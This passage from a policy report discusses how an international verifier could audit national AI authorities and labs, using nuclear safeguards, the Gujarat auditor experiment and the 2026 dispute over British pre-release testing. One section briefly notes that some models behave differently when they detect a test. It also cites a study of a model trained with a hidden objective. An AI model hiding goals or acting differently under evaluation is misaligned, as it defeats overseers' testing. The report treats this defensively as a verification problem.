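Cottier reviewed how WADA had handled the file, but his findings don't settle what happened in the hotel. Real contamination would have produced low concentrations and traces in the kitchen, but a successful cover-up could have produced the same evidence, because police from the swimmers' own state collected the kitchen samples two months late. WADA may well have reached the right decision, but it had no way to convince people who distrusted China because it hadn't taken its own samples while they could still have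 been useful. An AI agreement should let the verifier send its own inspectors to the site within days when an authority proposes to excuse a serious breach by a lab that is important to its government.

### A procedure for auditing an AI authority

The IAEA already reviews national nuclear regulators when their governments ask, as it did in Japan. It has also offered states an advisory service on accounting for nuclear material since 2004 (IAEA, 2021). When an IAEA team reviewed South Korea's regulator, it interviewed people from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and the power company as well. These reviews are a good basis for auditing an AI authority, but an AI agreement should require an audit every year or two and let the verifier choose the auditors and which files and sites they inspect.

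#### Records

Auditors should start with the authority's register of everything it has received, including cases it closed without a finding. If they choose cases only from completed reports, they will miss any that officials dropped. They could pick some cases at random and add the largest training runs and the labs in which the government has the biggest interest. For each case, they need the lab's original submission, the inspectors' notes, every draft and the final declaration. They can then see whether a figure changed and who changed it.

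The authority might alter the files before the auditors arrive, as happened in Moscow. WADA was lucky to have an older copy. An AI verifier can get a similar safeguard without holding any secret files if it asks the authority for a "hash" of each document on the day the authority receives it. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the contents of a detailed log from its hash alone, but changing even one digit in the file produces a different hash. An auditor who opens the file two years later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the original one.

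The UN Scientific Advisory Board says such audit trails could be among the first methods used, since it expects advanced checks built into chips to take several years. A hash prevents officials from changing old records unnoticed, but it can't show that the lab's log was true in the first place, and a lab could leave a run out of the register.

#### Staff interviews

The auditors should choose whom to interview, including junior inspectors and people who have recently left, and speak to them without managers present. They should ask an inspector to describe the last finding that a superior disliked, and then look for it in the files, because general questions about independence will get general answers. If nobody can remember such a finding, the auditors should ask how the authority settled its most difficult case.

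Harack and colleagues think access to key people can work when little is at stake but is very hard to make credible in a secretive setting. Staff in a country that punishes leaks will probably repeat the official account, so interviews are most useful for finding out which files to open. The auditors should never let the authority know which employee suggested a file.

#### Repeated tests

The auditors should recalculate some declarations from the raw logs with their own software. If the authority reported a run of 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations and the auditors get 3.5 × 10²⁶, they can ask which stages of training it left out. They should also repeat some capability tests on the version of the model that the lab gave the authority.

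Auditors can test the authority's skill by giving its staff realistic logs that contain a known error and asking them to find it. WADA similarly sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, some disguised as ordinary samples. An authority that misses the planted error may be honest but unable to catch a lab that lies, as South Korea's ministry may have been.

States will worry about who sees the logs and models. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and guard, where agreed software could examine the files and release only the result. Such a centre would raise security problems that have no publicly known solution. Until those are solved, auditors could work in a secure room at the authority, without their own devices. Because the host would control the computers there, auditors should at least be able to recalculate the most important totals by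 hand.

#### Unannounced re-inspection

Last, the auditors should revisit sites that the authority has recently declared clean. They should arrive within days, before a lab can move chips or delete logs, and neither the lab nor the authority should know beforehand which site they have picked. National officials could accompany them on the same terms as under INFCIRC/153, provided they don't delay the visit. The auditors would count the chips, read the job logs and ask the lab's staff what the national inspectors had asked to see. The staff's answers would show whether the inspectors had skipped part of the building, even if the figures the inspectors reported were right.

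The number of return visits depends on how many false reports the verifier is willing to miss. The verifier should make some return visits every year, even when the authority has an excellent record, because a state planning one large violation would have good reason to build up such a record first.

#### What to do with the results

Every audit will find mistakes, and their direction is more informative than their number. If honest errors were equally likely to make a figure too high or too low, the chance of ten in a row making it too low would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But honest errors can also skew low, because forgetting a stage of training always lowers the total. The auditors should therefore check whether the authority forgets stages mainly for the labs in which its government has an interest.

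The verifier should publish separate scores for records, interviews, repeated tests and re-inspections instead of an average. It can then use the scores to decide how much to inspect, as nuclear inspectors use the quality of a state's accounting system under paragraph 81. If the agreement allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at a site, a good audit might reduce the number to 15, and an unexplained gap between a log and a declaration would raise it to 50 until the authority explained the gap. The verifier should inspect the largest training runs directly whatever the score, because one false report about them could matter more than many accurate reports about smaller runs. A new head of the authority or a change in its law should trigger a new audit.

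Refusing access also needs a fixed consequence. South Korea twice turned IAEA inspectors away from its laser centre, and at the time the agency had no right to insist. An AI agreement could require the verifier to move straight to the maximum number of inspection days for every lab in a country if that country's authority blocks an auditor from a file, a person or a site.

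## Getting evidence that does not pass through the authority

An audit can show that a national authority changed a figure or skipped a building, but the auditors still start from what the authority chose to collect. A verifier can learn more if it also gets evidence directly from the labs, their employees, their computers and inspectors from other countries. The sponsor government has some power over all of these sources, so the verifier should use several that would be hard to block all at once.

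| Source | How the sponsor government could block it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reports straight from labs | Secrecy and export laws, pressure on the lab | A false figure that the lab gives to everyone |
| Whistleblowers | Prosecution, threats, small and loyal teams | Breaches that nobody involved wants to reveal |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Refusing entry, tampering, hiding chips | Whether a permitted model is dangerous |
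| Inspectors from other states | Refusing entry, or a quiet deal between the states | Activity at sites outside the agreement |
| Outside evaluators | Pressure on labs, control of clearances or funding | Anything about models the lab keeps from them |

### Direct reports from labs

The easiest extra source to add is a second copy of the lab's report. An agreement could require each lab to send its figures to the verifier and the authority at the same time. If the authority then declares a lower figure than the lab reported, the verifier will notice without opening the authority's files.

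A lab may need its government's permission to report directly. Technical details of a training run can fall under export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026. A lab that depends on government contracts might also stay quiet if an official asked it to. The agreement should therefore require every state to mandate direct reporting by law and to protect labs that report accurately. A government could repeal its law, but other states would see the repeal.

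Some reporting already happens without such a law. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a voluntary framework for public incident reports that OpenAI offered in September after it identified six new incidents. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed such efforts but thought that relying on the companies' goodwill was not enough. In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

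A lab has less reason to voluntarily report a training run that breaks an international limit, especially if its government wanted the run. Direct reports from labs are good at exposing officials who alter a figure, but they can't expose a lab and a government that have agreed on the same false figure.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Someone at the lab usually knows the true figure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways to check an agreement. They consider these programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic and expect whistleblowing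 and interviews to work for a wide range of claims.

The number of people matters a great deal. If n people know about a violation and each has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 people has a 1% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, so it is too optimistic for a project whose managers pick staff for loyalty and tell each of them only part of the plan.

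Existing laws mostly protect people who report to their own state. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers certain lab employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or particular people inside the company. It would not protect an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to an international verifier. An AI agreement would need to protect such reports too. The verifier should never give a whistleblower's name to the national authority, since Japanese officials reportedly revealed a nuclear whistleblower's identity to the company involved. The verifier should also be able to offer whistleblowers money and a home in another country. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting reports to a narrow set of subjects and keeping them confidential, which would make it easier for governments to accept the channel.

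Iraq in the 1990s shows both the value of an insider and the risk the insider takes. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to United Nations inspectors. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted more about its biological weapons. Kamel went home the following February and was killed within days. He had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons, which turned out to be largely true, but his word alone could not prove it. A verifier should use an informant mainly to decide which records and sites to check.

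### Evidence from chips and data centres

Unlike people, computers can't be threatened with prison, but a government can tamper with the instruments that monitor them. Baker and colleagues divide technical verification into four checks. Two test whether a lab produced a declared model in the way it says, and whether that model has the properties the rules require. The other two look for undeclared work, one at known data centres and the other at hidden ones. Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

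Three of the six approaches in their report collect evidence from the hardware. Security features inside a chip could record traces of what it has run, for experts to analyse confidentially. This would give the fullest view, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips might need replacing. A network tap is a separate device, vetted by both sides, that copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could show how hard the chips are working, while a secure computer re-runs samples of the declared work to check whether the results match.

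These measurements allow what researchers call compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much work a data centre could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed and checks whether the rest is enough for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips, running at the speed in the earlier training example, can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A secret run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 24% of that, so the verifier has to account for more than 76% to rule one out. If three such sites could train a model together, each would need to contribute only 8% of its yearly capacity, and the verifier would have to account for more than 92% at every site. Scher and Thiergart count such distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

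Governments that want to cheat can probably still defeat the hardware methods. Baker and colleagues expect this to remain true until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but that most methods needed years of work. In the meantime, they recommend that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that states that distrust all the monitoring devices could, as an expensive last resort, turn the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it.

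The sponsor has the least control over records held abroad. As Barnett points out, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Their sales records show roughly how many chips a country should have, apart from smuggled ones. China's government can't alter a Taiwanese factory's records. The US government has more influence, because American companies design most of the chips and it could press them to withhold their own records.

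Even perfect measurements of computing power can prove only that a training run stayed under the limit, not that the limit was low enough to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model.

### Inspectors from other states

#### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were long-standing rivals under military rule. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After both returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites, starting in 1987 with Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

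ABACC has a small permanent staff and a four-member commission, with two members each from Argentina and Brazil. Each government keeps accounts of its own nuclear material and sends them to the agency. ABACC draws inspectors from a pool of roughly 100 specialists, most of whom normally work for nuclear bodies in the two countries. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, so each inspector comes from the country that would have most to fear from a false report.

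Under this arrangement, the national authorities remain in charge of the paperwork but do not carry out the inspections. An obvious weakness is that the two governments could agree to overlook each other's breaches. To guard against that, a four-party agreement from December 1991 lets the IAEA make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions while coordinating its visits with ABACC.

Host governments can still limit what inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the surrounding pipes and equipment but kept the centrifuges covered.

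The United States and China would find the ABACC model much harder to copy. Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier, and neither had a large technological lead to protect. An American or Chinese engineer who visited the other country's data centres could bring home valuable ideas. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Curi notes that some think this unlikely because of the fierce competition. Chip counts would be a more realistic place to start, because government inspectors would learn less from counting chips than a competitor's engineers would from testing a model.

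#### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, goes further by letting an international body deal directly with companies. Under its 1957 treaty, operators of civil nuclear plants send the European Commission descriptions of their plants and accounts of their nuclear material. The Commission's own inspectors have a right of access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. A government may send officials to accompany them as long as this causes no delay. If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order, or issue one itself in an emergency and seek the court's approval afterwards.

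The Commission can also punish a company without relying on the company's government. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, take away nuclear material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German firm, under outside administration after the firm sent nuclear material to the United States without recording it properly. In 2004 it ordered Britain to deal with an old storage pond at Sellafield where inspectors could not adequately check the material. The British state owned the site's operator, so the Commission was directly challenging a sponsor.

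During the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom's inspections would mean Western Europe inspecting itself. The complaint was reasonable, since allies may all want inspections to find no violations. The IAEA therefore checks nuclear material in Euratom's member states as well.

Among existing AI bodies, the EU AI Office is closest to the Euratom model because it supervises labs directly. But Euratom's members accepted a common court and gave up some sovereignty as part of a wider European project. The United States and China share no such court, and neither is likely to let an international official take over one of its labs. They might agree more readily to the first part of the Euratom system, in which companies report directly to the international body and inspectors work for it.

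### Outside evaluators

An inspector can't tell what a model can do by counting chips. That requires tests, some of which private organisations already run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks labs whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

The lab usually chooses these evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that claims about AI safety still depend on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

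Refusing the labs' money doesn't remove every tie. METR, a leading evaluator, has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, but some White House officials and AI executives think such groups are too close to the companies. Curi's example is that one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the investigation had finished by then. Labs and safety officials also point out that the field is small and that people who have worked at a lab are well suited to testing its models. These points are fair, but they won't satisfy a foreign government that already suspects a cover-up.

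#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make outside auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

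Under the old system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

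- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

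Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives seem to explain the change, rather than better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimated improvement, and capping the highest readings reduced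 it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Every plant under the new rules received the whole package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that this part helped on its own. In both groups, about three plants in ten filed no audit, and the reform did not clearly change that, which matters because honest auditors are little use if the companies with the worst results can avoid being audited.

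#### What carries over to AI

Payment from a central pool carries over most easily, and the levy on computing capacity suggested earlier for the authority's budget could also fund it. But it matters who runs the pool. Gujarat's regulator wanted accurate readings and helped design the reform. A government with a conflict of interest as a sponsor could use the pool to reward lenient evaluators, which would only replace the lab's influence with its own.

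Random assignment is harder because it needs enough qualified evaluators. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat study, but far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well. Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind. A verifier could assign evaluators by lot every two or three years, excluding those with close ties to the lab.

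Re-checks would be the hardest to copy. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar numbers. With AI, the result depends on how skilfully the tester draws out the model's abilities, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The lab would have to preserve the exact version of the model for the second team, and even then two honest teams might disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, each might report what it expected the other to find.

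Planted faults, like those suggested for testing the authority's own staff, offer a better measure of accuracy. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. The result suggests that an honest, well-paid evaluator may still miss a serious problem without such access. An international verifier could give evaluators similar exercises and base part of their pay on their success.

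#### The clearinghouse proposal

In their Federation of American Scientists article, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a US federal clearinghouse with some of the features tested in Gujarat. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job, so labs would no longer choose their own.

Unlike the Gujarat system, the proposal would let companies opt in to the fees, so a lab that expected a bad result might stay out. The article's four main recommendations also leave out random re-checks, which gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to fear being caught. An international version should make participation compulsory and include random re-checks.

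The clearinghouse would also belong to the US government. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies, and that this makes private auditors under federal oversight necessary. But *Slaughter* would probably let a president dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders if they exercised executive power. The plan deals well with the labs' influence over auditors, but it does rather poorly at limiting the government's.

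Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would give the money to an independent non-profit that takes advice from industry and civil society. That is better for this purpose, although a non-profit based in the sponsor's country would still have to obey that country's laws. If other governments are to rely on the results, the international verifier should hold the money and assign the assessments.

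### The dispute over Britain's access

Unlike private evaluators, a foreign government's institute has public money, staff with security clearances and little interest in protecting another country's labs. UK AISI began testing American models before their release soon after it was created in 2023, but labs have given it that access voluntarily.

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK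 AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The sourcing is fairly strong, though nobody appears to have published the request itself.

The American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked to justify the policy, the official said, "Because they're American companies". The security argument is plausible. A model that finds weaknesses in software endangers everyone who uses it, and a government will want to repair its own systems first. Britain has the same reason to want early access, since a model that can attack American systems can attack British ones.

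Anthropic appeared to comply. It had already released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". Stan reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. British testers could presumably use those models like any other customer, but they had lost the chance to find problems before the public did.

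On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that labs could again give Britain early access. Reuters received no immediate response from the White House or either company, according to its story in The Straits Times.

Washington could interrupt the tests with a request, without a statute or court order, because the labs depended on the government in so many other ways. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new OpenAI and Anthropic models. Washington also decided to restore British access. A rival's testers would have been in a much weaker position than Britain's, since Britain is a close ally with an exceptionally well-funded institute.

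A government hiding a bad test result could give the same security reason, and foreign testers could not tell the difference, though none of this suggests that Washington was hiding one. Foreign testers would also have little reason to trust the first review if CAISSI carried it out, because the centre reportedly has a link to the White House.

An agreement could accommodate the security concern by giving the home government a short head start. For example, its testers might have sole access to a model for 14 days, after which the lab would have to give the same version to evaluators chosen by the verifier. This duty should be set in law and take effect automatically, so that a government wanting more time would have to ask for it openly.

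### Classified government projects

Secrecy law closes most of these routes when a government secretly develops a model itself or hires a lab to do so. The lab is barred from telling foreigners about the project. Outside evaluators need security clearances from the government they are supposed to check. An American who takes classified evidence of a treaty breach to an international body can face prosecution, because the lawful channels for disclosing it are inspectors general and congressional committees. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence. Barnett expects that states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes.

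The nuclear treaties offer only a partial answer. Euratom's inspectors have no authority over material that a state is preparing for defence purposes or has placed in a military establishment. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors, as long as it doesn't make weapons. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, began talks with the IAEA in 2022 about special procedures meant to keep track of its fuel without revealing how the submarine works.

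An AI verifier could similarly measure the size of a secret project without seeing its contents. Suppose sales records show that a country has received 2 million advanced chips and inspectors find 1.9 million at declared sites. The missing 100,000 chips would be enough for the 100-day training run described at the start. The verifier would not know whether such a run had taken place, but it could tell other states that one was possible.

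Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads that the host had hidden under covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and switch off computers during a challenge inspection. Switching off computers would be a problem in an AI agreement, because inspectors need to check the computers, and the host could turn them back on as soon as the inspectors left.

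Limits on the cables between groups of chips might work better. Scher and Thiergart describe connections that are fast within a group of, say, 128 chips but very slow to the outside. Such a group can run a model and send out its answers, but can't exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a big training run. Inspectors would have to see the hardware and keep monitoring it, but they wouldn't have to read any code. A defence ministry might accept that for computers that only run models.

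A government would not accept this arrangement at a site where it wanted to train a model. Other states would then have to rely on satellites, spies and chip records. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but that third parties find it hard to verify. There is also much less evidence once training is over because, as Barnett explains, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few.

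If governments insist on exempting military sites, the agreement should at least cap the number of chips there. At the speeds used above, 10,000 chips would need about 2.4 years to perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The cap would have to fall over time because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites.

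## Deciding how far to rely on the authority's reports

Even a verifier with good sources of its own will take many facts from the national authority, because nobody can inspect every site or interview every engineer. How many of those facts the verifier needs to check depends on how likely the authority is to protect the labs its government sponsors. Researchers have not measured that likelihood for AI, but they have measured how American regulators treat public bodies that break environmental law.

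### How strictly governments punish one another

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned US facilities that do the same job under the same rules. For the Clean Air Act, they used 2000–2011 records on 3,102 power plants, 11% of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them government-owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 2010–2013 records on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities. They controlled for differences between states and years, and for each facility's size, past violations and local economy.

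| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious "high-priority" clean air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations, drinking water | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
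| A fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The differences in clean air compliance are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the rules in a given year, so a 9% higher rate means roughly one extra violator per hundred facilities. The most useful result for a verifier is that regulators were about as likely to take some punitive step against a public violator as against a private one, but clearly less likely to impose a fine. Because a punitive step could be no more than a warning, someone who only counted enforcement actions would have missed the leniency.

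Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public hospital has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a town's water utility costs the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the only supplier. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative disputes over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation. A government that sponsors an AI lab could likewise exempt the lab through legislation, and would then have no breach to hide.

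The study is limited evidence about AI because it mostly measures how one level of government treats another. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and nearly all of the public water utilities, while the states and the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforced the law. An AI authority could be more tempted to be lenient, since it would report on labs that its own government pays or partly owns. But the labs are also companies, and a fine on one would fall mainly on private shareholders. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at a much wider range of facilities, public ones still broke clean air rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

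The data also include only violations that regulators recorded. If officials left out some violations by public facilities, the real gap would be larger than the measured one, as Konisky and Teodoro point out for water. An AI authority could easily omit breaches in the same way, so a verifier should not rely on the authority's own list to detect favouritism.

### Tests for lenient treatment

#### Penalties for like conduct

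Raw totals of breaches can mislead. Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major US facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. That share depends partly on how many major facilities were public, and it doesn't show how regulators responded. A verifier should compare breaches of the same kind and size, such as declarations that arrived a month late, and check what happened to each lab afterwards.

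With only a few labs, a statistical test will detect only blatant favouritism. Suppose an authority handles 12 late declarations, six from sponsored labs and six from others, and imposes six fines. If only one fine goes to a sponsored lab, the probability of a split at least that favourable to sponsored labs arising by chance is about 4%. If two do, the probability is about 28%, which is only weak evidence of favouritism. In that case, the verifier would learn more by comparing the files of two similar cases.

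Changes in sponsorship can help show whether the government's interest affects an authority's reports, because the lab stays the same while the interest changes. If an authority took 20 days to forward a finding about a lab before the government bought shares in the lab, and 90 days to forward one afterwards, the authority should have to explain the delay. The choice of comparison group also matters, because after a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, a difference in how two labs are treated might come from harshness towards one rather than leniency towards the other.

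#### Figures just below a limit

In the Gujarat audit experiment, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59% and that many of the false readings lay just under the limit. By the end of the experiment, auditors under the new rules were reporting figures statistically equal to the true ones, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. Clustering just under a limit can therefore show that people are misreporting, and its disappearance can show that a reform has worked.

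To run this test on AI, the verifier needs to see runs on both sides of the limit. An agreement with a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could require labs to declare every run above 10²⁶. Suppose 12 declared runs fall within 10% of the limit, and 10 of them are below it. If a run this close were equally likely to land on either side, 10 or more of the 12 would fall below the limit about 2% of the time.

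Clustering just under the limit would not prove that anyone lied, since a lab that knows the limit can honestly plan a run to stop at 2.9 × 10²⁶. To tell planning from misreporting, the verifier can recalculate the totals for the runs nearest the limit from job logs and power records, and check whether any stayed under it only because the authority left out a stage of training. Clustering only at sponsored labs would be more suspicious than clustering at all labs.

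A related test is to check whether reported figures jump when machines replace people. China introduced automatic air monitors partly because it suspected local tampering with the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a type of fine dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the air did not change that day, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low. Better instruments could explain some of the jump, but online searches for masks and air filters also rose, so residents apparently learned something from the new readings.

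An AI verifier could install power meters at declared data centres on different dates and check whether each site's reported computing rises when its meter starts working. The labs would know about the meters, but any lab that began reporting more computing would have to explain the difference from its earlier reports.

#### Findings that cost the government something

A verifier should also ask whether the authority has ever published a finding that hurt its own government, and how much. The inventory of interests helps in judging the harm, since a critical report on a foreign lab does the government little damage.

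How much weight to give an embarrassing announcement also depends on when it was made and who found the problem. NISA's 2002 announcement that TEPCO had falsified records must have hurt a government that relied on nuclear power, but workers had found the falsification, and NISA later missed or tolerated much that mattered more. One such announcement should increase trust in the authority somewhat, but that trust should fade if no similar announcements follow.

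### How many sites to inspect

A verifier can estimate how much work a trustworthy authority would save it. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A state declares 60 sites, three of the declarations are false, and an inspection always reveals a falsehood. If the verifier inspects n sites at random, its chance of missing all three is

M = (60 − n)(59 − n)(58 − n) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58)

The formula multiplies the chances that the verifier skips each of the three false sites in turn. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, M must be at most 0.1. M is 0.107 with 31 inspections and 0.096 with 32, so a verifier working alone must visit 32 sites, more than half of the total.

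An honest authority that independently catches each falsehood half the time, and reports whatever it catches, has a 0.5³, or 0.125, chance of missing all three. If M is the chance that the verifier misses all three, the chance that both do is 0.125 × M. Five inspections are enough to bring that below 0.1, which is 27 fewer than the verifier would need without the authority.

But the verifier can't be sure that the authority is honest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it conceals everything. In that case it contributes nothing and the multiplier is 1. In the other 70% of cases the multiplier is 0.125. The average is

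0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.3875

and the verifier needs 22 inspections.

| Chance that the authority conceals everything | Multiplier | Sites the verifier must inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.2125 | 14 |
| 30% | 0.3875 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.5625 | 26 |
| 100%, or no authority at all | 1 | 32 |

A 30% chance of concealment therefore eliminates 17 of the 27 visits saved, even though the authority is probably honest. The loss is this large partly because one order from a minister can suppress all three findings together. If officials instead dropped each finding independently, with a 30% chance each time, some would probably still get through and 17 inspections would be enough.

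Training the authority's inspectors would help little. Even if an honest authority caught every falsehood, a 30% chance of total concealment would still leave the verifier with 19 sites to inspect, only three fewer than before. Cutting the chance of concealment to 10% would instead reduce the number by eight. A state that wants fewer foreign inspectors should therefore protect the authority from ministers before buying better software for its staff.

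#### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends heavily on there being three false declarations. If only one is false, a verifier working alone must inspect 54 of the 60 sites, and an honest authority only reduces that to 48. Random inspection is good at finding widespread misreporting but poor at finding a single large violation, which is probably what other states fear most. This is another reason to inspect the biggest sites every time.

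Inspections will also miss some false declarations. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. If an inspection caught a false declaration four times in five, a verifier working alone would need 40 visits instead of 32.

The calculation doesn't cover undeclared sites. If the state trains its secret model at a 61st site, inspecting all 60 declared sites will find nothing, and even an honest authority may not know the other site exists. To find undeclared sites, the verifier needs other evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images and unusual investments in electricity supply. It should report separately on whether the declarations are accurate and whether the list of sites is complete, because people could otherwise take a high score on accuracy as reassurance about both.

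#### Where the 30% might come from

A verifier can start with a guess at the chance of concealment and revise it as the authority builds up a record, though no formula can derive that chance from an organisation chart. If an honest authority would publish a finding that hurts its government in 20% of years, and a concealing one in 2%, a single such finding would multiply the odds that the authority is honest by ten. The chance of concealment would fall from 30% to about 4%, and the verifier would need nine inspections.

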